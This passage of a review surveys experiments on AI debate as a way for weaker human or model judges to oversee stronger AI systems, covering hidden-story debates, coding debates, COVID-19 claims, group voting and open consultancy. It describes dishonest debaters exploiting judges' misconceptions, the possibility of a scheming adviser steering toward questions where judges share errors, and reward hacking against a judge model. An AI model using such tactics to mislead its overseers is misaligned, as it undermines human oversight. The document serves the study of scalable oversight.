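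The information gap between the debaters and the judge also shrinks as a debate goes on. Bowman pointed out that debaters who kept quoting would eventually reveal the whole story, and the judge could then ignore their arguments. In the actual debates, they quoted only 3.5% of the text.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. This is weak evidence about debates on physics, because a debater who could read the story could often refute a false claim with a single quote. The judges also read the whole exchange, so the experiment did not test the 2018 idea that a judge could evaluate only one small step at the end.

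The participants were unusually well prepared. The judges were also debaters, learned the correct answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The questions were about old science fiction stories, so the judges had no stake in the answers. Michael and colleagues did not test judges who began with strong opinions, or questions about politics and ethics.

### What changed after 2022

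The group's results conflict less than the titles of its papers, which first said that debate does not help and later said that it does. In 2022, Parrish's team compared judges who read arguments with judges who had only the passage and quotes. The 2023 experiment compared judges of debates with judges who heard from a single adviser, who was wrong half the time. Debate could easily be more helpful than such an adviser without adding anything to a good set of quotes.

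The debates themselves also changed in several ways at once:

- Judges could not see the story.
- They had no time limit.
- They could ask questions and demand particular quotes.
- Debates had no fixed end.
- Most of the debaters had experience of competitive debate, whereas the earlier arguments came from freelance writers.
- The group left out questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two of context.

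Michael and colleagues thought that hiding the story, leaving the length open and letting judges speak had probably all helped, but no experiment varied these one at a time. In pilot debates without judge participation, basic misunderstandings went uncorrected, and honest debaters stopped too early because they overestimated how clear their case was. But Khan and colleagues later found that human judges of AI debates were equally accurate with and without asking questions. Live questions may matter more with human debaters, who can adapt better to them, or they may not have been the decisive change.

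The 2023 study did not test judges on quotes without arguments, which had been the most useful condition in 2022. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy cannot come from the amount of text quoted, because consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did. It could come from the balance of the quotes, since one debater always has a reason to quote the passages that support the correct answer. If so, judges might have done just as well with both sides' quotes and no arguments. Khan and colleagues tried this with an AI judge, which was more accurate with the quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

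## Human judges of debates between AI systems

By 2023 there were AI systems that could debate, as the 2019 call had anticipated, although GPT-4 debated weakly in New York University's experiment. Khan and colleagues, from University College London, Anthropic and other organisations, got better arguments from the models available at the end of that year and had 21 people judge the debates. This was the first large experiment in which people judged debates between AI systems, and their paper on it won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

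### How the debaters chose their arguments

In the main test, the debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. As in New York University's debates, the judge could not read the story but could trust verified quotes from it. In each of three rounds, the two debaters could write up to 150 words each and a consultant up to 300, so both formats allowed 900 words per session.

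The debater wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of GPT-4 Turbo, which could not see the story, read each version next to a dummy reply from the opponent ("My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong") and predicted which answer was correct. The debater used the version that made its own answer look most probable. This method, called best-of-16 sampling, needs no answer key, so it pushes both honest and dishonest debaters towards whatever convinces a judge. It roughly imitates training a model to win debates, but leaves the model unchanged.

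Khan and colleagues also tried having a critic model with access to the story suggest improvements to a draft. Choosing among finished versions produced more persuasive arguments than this did, so the main test with people used only that method.

The hardest part was getting the models to defend wrong answers, because they often conceded. Concessions make debate look more effective than it is, because any judge can pick the winner when one side gives up. When the team gave dishonest debaters tips on deception, judge accuracy rose, usually because these debaters then admitted that their answer was wrong. The team therefore gave both sides the same instructions, and improved the instructions by checking how often debaters won on either side. Questions about stories also helped, since a long story usually contains quotes that seem to support a tempting wrong answer.

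### Paid judges without feedback

The team hired fluent English speakers as judges through Pareto, a company that supplies workers for such tasks, and paid them $35 an hour. Thirty candidates first practised on 24 easier questions about magazine articles and learned the correct answer after each one. They then judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The team kept 21 of the candidates, based on their agreement with one another and their explanations.

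Choosing judges by how much they agreed with the other candidates apparently worked. When Khan and colleagues checked afterwards, ranking the candidates by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. But this works only when most candidates are right. On a question that fools most people, a judge who spots the lie disagrees with the majority and gets a low rank.

During practice, judges also received a score that rewarded them for stating their true confidence. Many mistakenly believed they should always claim to be as sure as possible. The team dropped the score and had them play a calibration game instead. From then on, the judges never learned whether their verdicts were correct.

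### 88% with debate, 78% with a consultant

The main test collected 953 judgments on 47 hard QuALITY questions, each with two possible answers. Language models judged the same questions.

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% figure for humans comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, in which people saw only the question and the two answers. The 28-point gain over no help is therefore approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same 47 questions.

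Half of the human sessions were static, meaning the judge only read a finished transcript. In static consultancies, GPT-4 Turbo questioned the consultant in the judge's place. Debate had a clear advantage in the static sessions (p = 0.001). When judges asked the questions themselves, the evidence for an advantage was much weaker (p = 0.048) and similar in strength to that from New York University's experiment. Part of debate's advantage in the static sessions may therefore come from GPT-4 Turbo asking poor questions.

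The 88% is also well above the 78% that New York University's judges reached with GPT-4 debaters. Selecting persuasive arguments probably explains little of the difference. Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller human experiments before the main one, beginning with GPT-4 debaters that used the first argument they wrote, and judge accuracy in static debates was between 86% and 92% in all of them. More detailed instructions to the debaters may have helped, such as advice to attack the opponent's case in the second round and answer criticism in the third. The questions were also clearer, because the team used only those that every careful reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous.

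People were somewhat underconfident when judging debates. Judges were at least 75% sure of their verdicts in 65% of static debates, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. An overseer could accept such verdicts and examine the rest more closely. Combining several people's verdicts on a question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. But each person read a newly generated debate, so combining verdicts evened out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'.

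The models were worse judges in several ways. They were overconfident, and they favored longer arguments even when these were weaker. They also gave invented quotes as much credence as verified ones until the team rewrote the models' instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, became less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds.

### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

Khan and colleagues called their paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They measured persuasiveness by Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of

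1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

of their debates. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers in between, so neither gained from having the easier side.

GPT-4 Turbo judged a tournament of twenty debaters. The debaters were versions of four models from 2023 and differed in how they selected or refined their arguments. The team also gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive overall. When two copies of a model debate each other, this gap determines how often the judge is right. With a 200-point gap, for instance, the judge should be right about 76% of the time. The team then had copies of each model debate 400 new questions, and the judge was more accurate with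 the more persuasive models.

Selecting arguments had the opposite effect in consultancy, where it improved dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers and had more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

All of these results concern model judges. The evidence about people comes mainly from one experiment with 32 questions and 519 judgments, in which the debaters were Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (rated −60). People were less accurate with either of these weaker debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. But they were about equally accurate with both, even though the two debaters' ratings differ by much more than those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo (rated 141). Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models find different things persuasive.

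The experiment also compared different models, so it can't separate persuasiveness from general ability. A weaker model may understand the story less well and overlook useful quotes. Selecting among several arguments by the same model comes closer to changing persuasiveness alone. The human experiments with GPT-4 models show no clear gain from this selection, but they are a poor test because the questions and instructions also changed between them. The claim in the paper's title is plausible but largely untested for human judges.

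### What a hidden story leaves out

When the paper appeared, one reader complained that its abstract overstated the results by saying that debate "consistently helps" people and models answer questions, without mentioning that the experiment had tested only one task, in which the judge could not see the text. The reader pointed out that debaters and judges in this task may be equally intelligent and differ only in what they have read, whereas future AI systems may also reason better than their overseers. The reader thought a more natural test would use physics questions and a notably weaker judge, and compare debate with letting that judge solve the problem alone.

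One author largely agreed and promised to add caveats. The final abstract limits the finding to "the QuALITY comprehension task". Another reader wanted the title to say that persuasive debaters "led" to truthful answers in these experiments, because people in government might read only the title. The title was not changed.

This criticism rests on the difference between lacking information and lacking skill. A judge who lacks information could answer the question if given the missing text, while one who lacks skill has everything needed to work out the answer but cannot do it. Irving said in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that researchers need to ask in what respect the debaters know more than the judge. In these experiments the debaters' advantage was knowledge, he said, but it may be something else in tasks that require reasoning, or in wiring a house.

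Khan and colleagues tried tasks without a hidden text before they settled on stories. They first had two copies of GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard test sets, with a third copy as judge. On nine of the sets, the judge was less accurate than GPT-4 working alone. The team then tried science questions that GPT-4 usually got wrong, but the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively. To create a gap in skill, the team made Claude 2, a weaker model from 2023, the judge of debates between copies of GPT-4. Claude 2 did no better on general knowledge questions with the debates than without them.

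The team blamed the judge's poor ability to weigh arguments and recommended trying again with better models. The author who answered the criticism called these failures weak evidence because they came from a few weeks' work, and described a test that could change their mind. Once GPT-5 existed, it would debate with GPT-4 as the judge and no hidden text. If GPT-4 gained nothing on tasks where GPT-5 was much better, that would be evidence against debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later used newer models as judges in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and maths once the judge was capable enough.

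### Judging code without knowing how to program

*nyu code debates update postmortem* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers at New York University tested a gap in skill between human judges and AI debaters. They hired five people who could not program, all of whom had judged debates for Khan's team. The judges saw a short computer program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce.

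One program counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", and its input was "Hello world". The correct output is 0, and the wrong answer was 1. Such a question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a programmer can find the answer by going through the code line by line, but someone who cannot read code has to rely on the debaters. Judges could also search the web, for example to look up what a command does.

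The researchers ran two small pilots, each with four questions, ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used fairly easy programs and GPT-4 Turbo. The second used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024.

| Correct verdicts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy programs, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder programs, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

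Judges did slightly worse with debate, but the sample was very small. Even if all 40 sessions had been independent, a difference this large between two equally good methods would appear by chance about a third of the time. The sessions were not independent, because the same five people judged the same few questions repeatedly. The researchers also report no results for judges working without an AI's help, so it is unclear whether either method helped.

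They interpret the pilots' high accuracy in consultancy as a failure of the test, not as a negative result for debate. The experiment was meant to imitate an AI system that can exploit its overseer's ignorance. Such a consultant should often succeed when it lies, but these consultants hardly ever did. In the second pilot, judges on average gave the correct answer a probability of 87.5% when the consultant was lying and only about 66% when it was honest. The averages imply that only two of those ten consultants were lying, so this evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the judges' explanations.

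One judge described a consultant that defended the answer 1 for "Hello world" by citing the program's "metaphorical" analysis of how sentences begin. Another consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5 and would not explain why. One debater argued for its opponent's answer. People can notice such blunders without understanding any code, and a more capable liar would not make them. Bad liars made consultancy look better than it is and left debate little room to improve on it, as may also have happened in the university's 2023 experiment.

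The researchers could not fix this by changing the programs' difficulty. On easy programs, the models usually knew the right answer and argued badly for the wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo stayed vague, and Claude 3 Opus switched sides, or refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On harder programs, Claude 3 Opus was more willing to defend wrong answers, but the honest side also made many mistakes. Giving the models a step-by-step record of what the program does, falsified for the dishonest side, made little difference. The researchers concluded that such experiments need models whose developers have not trained them to avoid deception.

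The judges' web searches were no more successful. Judges made only about one or two per session, and some searched for a variable name, which the programmer had made up, as if it were a command with a fixed meaning. Judges who don't know the programming language need an outside source, because a skilled liar could invent a consistent set of false rules that they couldn't otherwise detect. In the hidden-text setup, verified quotes serve this purpose. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

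### Missing facts or missing skill

Most of the evidence from the story debates suggests that debate helped by giving judges facts they lacked. In a survey that 16 of the 21 judges answered, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. In 67% of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. More persuasive models also used more and longer verified quotes, so a high persuasiveness rating may partly reflect skill at finding evidence. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo did best when it saw only the quotes and worst when it saw only the arguments. Human judges might differ, but Khan and colleagues did not test them with quotes alone.

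Debate's advantage over consultancy fits the same explanation. In 74% of the consultancies they decided wrongly, judges had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Once an opponent reveals that evidence, the judge needs only ordinary reading ability to understand it.

When the debaters are more skilled than the judge, revealing evidence is not enough, because the judge already has the whole program. The debaters would have to narrow their dispute to a step that a layperson can check, as in the 2018 proposal, but neither experiment required this. One of the coding judges reported working through an entire calculation and reaching the answer "step by step myself". This suggests that people can sometimes overcome a gap in skill, at least for easy programs, though the judge may have done so without the debaters' help.

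In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), laypeople judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in which no text was hidden from the judges. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. But the debates were about little-known developments in science and technology, so the debaters may again have helped mainly by supplying facts.

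## Judges who start with mistaken beliefs, alone and in groups

Irving and Askell feared that debate would make biased judges worse. The experiments with hidden stories could hardly test this, because the judges had no stake in the answers. Two later experiments recruited people who already held beliefs about the subject and recorded their answers before and after a debate.

### Mainstream and skeptical judges

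Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19. They first asked 650 Americans, recruited through the research-participant website Prolific, where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. They then chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks are ineffective.

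The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. Rahman's team kept claims that met six of the nine criteria in the 2019 call, including a plausible false answer and a connection to beliefs people already hold. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, and another was that the drug hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients.

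Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer. The models could cite web pages from a prepared pool of both reliable sources and misinformation. Judges could not open these pages, so they had no equivalent of the verified quotes in the hidden-text setup.

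Each condition had 448 sessions. Judge accuracy on the COVID-19 claims was as follows:

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |

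The final version of the paper adds human judgments of claims about climate change. In it, Rahman and colleagues put debate's overall lead at 4 to 10 points. The upper end comes from the COVID-19 claims.

Unequal gains would be a serious problem, because judges need the most help where their beliefs are wrong. If debate mainly helped people whose beliefs were already right, it would help least on questions where a misconception is widespread. Developers who trained a model on judges' verdicts would then often reward the dishonest debater on those questions.

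But the 15.2 and 4.7 points are debate's leads over consultancy. Compared with their own first answers, mainstream judges gained 6.9 points from debate and skeptical judges gained 7.0. The difference between the groups comes from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised skeptical judges' accuracy by 5.0. When judges had started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges still gave the right answer in 39.5% of cases, compared with 60.9% for skeptical judges. However, Rahman and colleagues' test of whether debate's lead depended on the judge's beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13), and the 4.7-point lead among skeptical judges could also be due to chance (p = 0.2).

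The skeptical judges also started out almost as accurate as the mainstream ones. Someone who thinks the virus was man-made may still know whether people without symptoms can carry it. So although debate helped the skeptical judges, these figures are not evidence that it corrected mistakes caused by their views.

The judges' confident mistakes come closer to the case Irving and Askell feared. When judges were wrong at first but at least 70% confident, they ended with the right answer in 33.3% of debates and 41.9% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they were wrong at first but at most 40% confident, they ended with the right answer in 61.5% of debates.

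The order of the experiment may have favoured debate. All 68 judges took part in consultancies first, and Rahman's team then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably more diligent. Their first answers were only slightly better than those in the consultancies, so they did not know much more about COVID-19, but diligent judges may well benefit more from a long argument.

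Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman's team measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives a claim and its actual truth value, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

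### Ten topics on which half the judges are wrong

Carro and colleagues chose beliefs that bear directly on the questions under debate. Their 507 participants, also from Prolific, judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, planets around other stars and images of black holes.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound or that nobody has managed to do so reliably. They then chose between two specific statements, each consistent with one of the general ones, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research and then gave up. The first statement in each pair is correct. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs, and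 removed some participants at random where one group was too large.

This sorting separated the judges far better than the COVID-19 survey had. Among those who later read a debate on the same specific question, people with the correct general belief were right 61.7% of the time before the debate, compared with only 20.0% for people with the mistaken one.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers did not tell the debaters what the judge believed, but required each to argue consistently with the general belief behind its statement. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater described Concorde, which carried paying passengers from 1976. The dishonest debater relied on the judge's misconception and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judge could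 not look anything up and had to decide which model to believe.

Each participant judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
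| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy, correct general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy, mistaken general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 | 7 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 |

After correction for the many tests in the paper, the overall rise with debate is statistically significant (p = .028), but neither group's rise is significant by itself.

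In the amplifier model of 2019, judges below some threshold get worse with debate, but these judges did not. Those with mistaken beliefs improved by 24 points, although they also had the most room to improve. They still chose the wrong answer in 56% of debates, so a model trained on their verdicts would be rewarded more often for lying than for honesty.

Carro's judges also held their beliefs weakly. The team chose topics that few people know well, and judges rated their confidence in their first answers at 58 out of 100 on average. Rahman's judges had firmer opinions about the pandemic but were mostly right about the specific claims. Neither experiment shows much about judges who are both wrong and deeply committed, apart from those who made confident mistakes about COVID-19.

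### How much of the gain is due to debate

After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, compared with about 46 expected from guessing. With so few judges, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, so the final result alone does not rule out chance.

The low starting point also raises the possibility of regression to the mean, in which an unusually low result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Many judges were probably close to guessing at first. If more guessers happen to be wrong than right, and some of them then change their minds, more of the changes will be improvements.

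The table allows a rough estimate of the effect of regression to the mean. Before the debate, 54 judges were wrong and 38 were right, and 23 later changed their answer. If those 23 had been a random selection of the judges, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one, for a net gain of 4 correct answers. In fact 19 moved to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, a net gain of 15. Random changes would produce a split at least that favourable less than 2% of the time. Regression to the mean could therefore explain part of the improvement but probably not all of it.

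Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. They found a significant rise with debate and no significant change with consultancy, but two such results can differ by chance. They report no direct test of debate against consultancy for the human judges, although the published figures are enough for one. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher with debate, with a margin of error of about 15 points (p ≈ 0.24). Accuracy rose 16.3 points with debate and fell 2.5 points with consultancy, a larger difference that would just pass the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.03). But any part of the rise that was due to the debate group's poor start is counted here as an effect of debate.

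In two other conditions of the same study, judges read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Adding them to the first 92 gives 324 judges, of whom 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. Because they started so close to chance, regression to the mean can explain very little of this rise. Fifty-eight judges changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. If both changes were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The pooled figures are better evidence that reading a debate helped than the headline result is, and they put the gain at about 10 points instead of 16. Debate's lead over consultancy is still uncertain, at 10 points with a margin of error of about 12.

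The two formats also differed in how judges took part, since they questioned a model in consultancy but only read a finished exchange in debate. Carro's team wrote the statements without having experts check them. One statement labelled true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, and one labelled false is that nobody has yet done this. Which is right depends on what counts as an organ, so some judges classed as mistaken may have used a stricter definition.

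### Asking about something the debate did not cover

A judge might accept the winning answer without changing the belief behind the original mistake. To test for this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the American ban, for example, the researchers asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

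These judges were right 50.6% of the time on the question they answered before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the new one afterwards. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 47.9% among those with mistaken general beliefs and fell from 73.2% to 70.7% among those with correct ones. Part of any change may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two questions.

Carro's team infer that the benefit carried over to the new question, because accuracy on it was 58.4%, almost the same as the 57.6% reached by judges who answered the debated question. But the margin of error on this comparison is about 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so the data are equally compatible with half the benefit carrying over, or none. Accuracy on the new question was also not significantly above chance.

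Even a clear success would have shown only that people can take a useful fact from a debate and apply it elsewhere, not that they had become better at judging arguments. The debaters had to defend the general belief as well as the specific statement, so anyone who believed the honest debater learned that Concorde had carried passengers. That fact nearly settles the question about the crash.

### Confident verdicts

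Judges' confidence was some guide to whether their verdicts were right. Carro's team combined judges from the main debate condition with those who later discussed their debate in groups, and found that 61.3% of their verdicts were right. This rose to 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and to 75.0% for those at 85 or above. Only 27.6% of verdicts had a confidence of 85 or above.

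About a quarter of the confident verdicts were therefore wrong, compared with 6% in Khan's debates about stories the judges couldn't read. One likely reason is that Khan's judges could trust the quotes, while Carro's judges had only the debaters' assertions.

Judges' confidence rose more after consultancy, where the AI has no opponent, than after debate, but their answers were worse. After consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy also rose. These confidence scores are not probabilities, because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident".

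Judges who were unsure before the debate seemed to gain more from it, by about 4 points, though this difference was not significant.

### Adding up votes

If single judges are right only slightly more often than chance, asking several of them may help. Under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, three independent judges who are each right with probability p reach a correct majority verdict with probability

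p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The gain from majority voting grows with the size of the group. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of seven judges is right 71.0% of the time, and that of 101 judges about 98%. If each judge is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches zero as the group grows.

Carro's team tested group voting without having the judges meet. They sorted 216 people who had already judged debates alone into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes in two ways. In a simple vote, the majority won. In a confidence-weighted vote, each judge's vote counted in proportion to their stated confidence, so one judge at 90 could outvote two at 40. The single judges in the table below are the 324 people from whom the team drew these groups. The team classed each group by the general belief most of its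 members held.

| Share right | Single judges | Simple vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate, mostly correct beliefs | 64.6% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| After debate, mostly correct beliefs | 70.2% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Before debate, mostly mistaken beliefs | 28.0% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| After debate, mostly mistaken beliefs | 44.1% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Before debate, all | 48.5% | 43.1% | 45.8% |
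| After debate, all | 58.6% | 62.5% | 65.3% |

(For single judges, "mostly" refers to the person's own general belief.)

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% with confidence-weighted voting is the largest in the study and statistically significant (p = .028). But it combines the effect of debate with two effects of voting. Voting lowered accuracy before the debate, when individual judges were right slightly less than half the time, and raised it afterward, when they were right more than half the time. Compared with single judges after the same kind of debate, a simple vote adds about 4 points and a weighted vote about 7.

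The theorem predicts that three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time will be right 62.8% of the time by majority vote, and Carro's groups reached 62.5%. The close match is partly luck, since the margin of error with 72 groups is about 11 points. Weighting votes by confidence gave a similarly small advantage, with 47 groups correct instead of 45.

Small differences between individual judges have larger effects when the judges vote. Khan's judges were right 88% of the time on average. Three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 96% of the time by majority vote, close to what Khan's team found when it combined verdicts.

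### Talking it over

Carro and colleagues also had 127 judges discuss the debate they had read. Groups of two to four met in an online chat for three to ten minutes, and a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. Each judge then answered again. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one.

Another 105 people each discussed their debate with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. In both settings, discussion raised people's confidence by about 5 points but improved their accuracy little or not at all, which would make their confidence less useful for deciding which verdicts to accept.

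One question in the 2019 call was whether groups of judges should vote or talk, and these results favour voting. Voting is also easier to organise, because the judges need not be available at the same time. However, the chats were short, and the judges had no source to consult during them. They had also all read the same 600 words, so they may have had little to tell one another.

### When judges share a mistake

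Voting cannot correct a misconception that the judges share, because their errors are then no longer independent.

Suppose there are 100 questions. On 70 of them, each judge is right with a probability of 75%. On the other 30, a common misconception reduces this to 25%. A single judge is right on 60 questions on average, just like the judges in the earlier example who were right 60% of the time on every question. But groups of these judges do much worse:

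| | Ordinary questions right, of 70 | Misconception questions right, of 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 52.5 | 7.5 | 60 |
| Majority of three | 59.1 | 4.7 | 63.8 |
| Majority of 101 | about 70 | about 0 | about 70 |

If their errors had been independent, 101 judges together would have been right on about 98 of the 100 questions. A shared misconception limits them to 70, and larger groups are more reliably wrong about the other 30.

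Carro's groups followed this pattern. When most members held the mistaken general belief, a simple vote before the debate was right 19.4% of the time, compared with 28.0% for single judges who held that belief. Debate raised these groups' accuracy to 41.7%. This was still below one half, so adding more members with the same belief would have made them less accurate. Weighting votes by confidence would not reliably help either, because people can be confident of a misconception.

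Choosing judges whose mistakes differ would solve this problem, but on a new question nobody knows which beliefs are mistaken. Carro's team could balance their groups because they had the answer key. They also assigned the statements, so the debaters could not choose what to argue about. A debater trained to win could learn to steer towards the 30 questions in the example, where it would beat a single judge three times out of four and a jury of 101 almost every time.

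## Comparing debate with an AI adviser that chooses its own answer

In the experiments with hidden stories, human judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But the consultant in those experiments had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Someone who consults an AI system normally hears the answer the system chose, which is often correct. A judge who believes everything this adviser says may do very well, so debate could beat consultancy and still be worse than asking the AI for its answer.

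### When judging does worse than trusting

Suppose an adviser answers 100 two-option questions and gets 90 right. A judge who always trusts it scores 90%. Another judge questions the adviser, then accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones, roughly as New York University's judges did with human consultants. This judge keeps 81 of the 90 correct answers and corrects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, scoring 87%, which is worse than always trusting the adviser.

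If the adviser is right on only 50 questions, the same judge keeps 45 correct answers and corrects 30 wrong ones. The judge scores 75%, compared with 50% for always trusting the adviser.

In general, if the adviser is right with probability a, and the judge rejects a share f of its correct answers and catches a share c of its wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

Judging an adviser's answers is more accurate than always accepting them only when (1 − a)c is larger than af, meaning the judge rejects more wrong answers than correct ones. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, a judge who rejects 2% of its correct answers does worse than one who always accepts, even if the first judge catches every mistake.

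An experiment on detecting lies, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), had a similar result. People who saw the predictions of a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time.

### Letting the adviser choose

Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should compare debate with an adviser that picks its own side. Roger's version is a way of training the adviser:

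1. The adviser chooses one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification.
3. A less expert judge reads both and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct.
4. The adviser receives that estimate as its reward.

After training, people use the adviser's answer. Later researchers also use the name for an untrained adviser whose answer a judge accepts or rejects.

Roger thought the training could make even a scheming adviser truthful. Suppose the best argument for the correct answer would make the judge 70% confident in it, and the best argument for the wrong answer would make the judge 60% confident in that one. An adviser that wants the highest reward will then defend the correct answer, even if it would prefer people to believe the wrong one.

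*Open consultancy* includes a small model in which an adviser that chooses its own answer works better than debate. Correct arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but single arguments vary a great deal in how convincing they are, and nobody can predict which ones will appeal to the judge. In a debate, the wrong argument will therefore often beat the correct one, and the verdict is close to chance. Because a lone adviser cannot predict the judge's reaction, it does best to choose the side whose arguments are more convincing on average, which is always the correct one. The model assumes that an argument is just as convincing next to its rebuttal as alone, which Roger called somewhat unrealistic.

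Khan, who had led the 2024 experiments with AI debaters, objected to that assumption in a comment on the post. A lone adviser could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a layperson might accept either argument. Debate is supposed to help by making the judge compare the two arguments. If wrong answers are as convincing as correct ones, a scheming adviser that chooses its own answer will argue for the wrong one every time, while one with assigned answers can argue for it only half the time. Roger replied that people should not consult an AI at all on questions where the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, but agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable systems.

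A later training experiment gives some support to Khan's side. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to convince a weaker judge model that its solutions to maths problems were correct, a setup close to Roger's. The reward kept rising, but after a while the solutions became less accurate as the model learned to exploit the judge's errors. Adding a critic delayed this and raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The judge was a language model, so the result may not hold for people.

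### Two experiments with an adviser that is right 75% of the time

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simple forms of help could improve on open consultancy with human judges. It used the looser version, in which the adviser is not trained to persuade. Both experiments used two-answer questions from contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. Participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

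The first experiment had 192 participants from Prolific, who each answered four questions. They gave a first answer, talked with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

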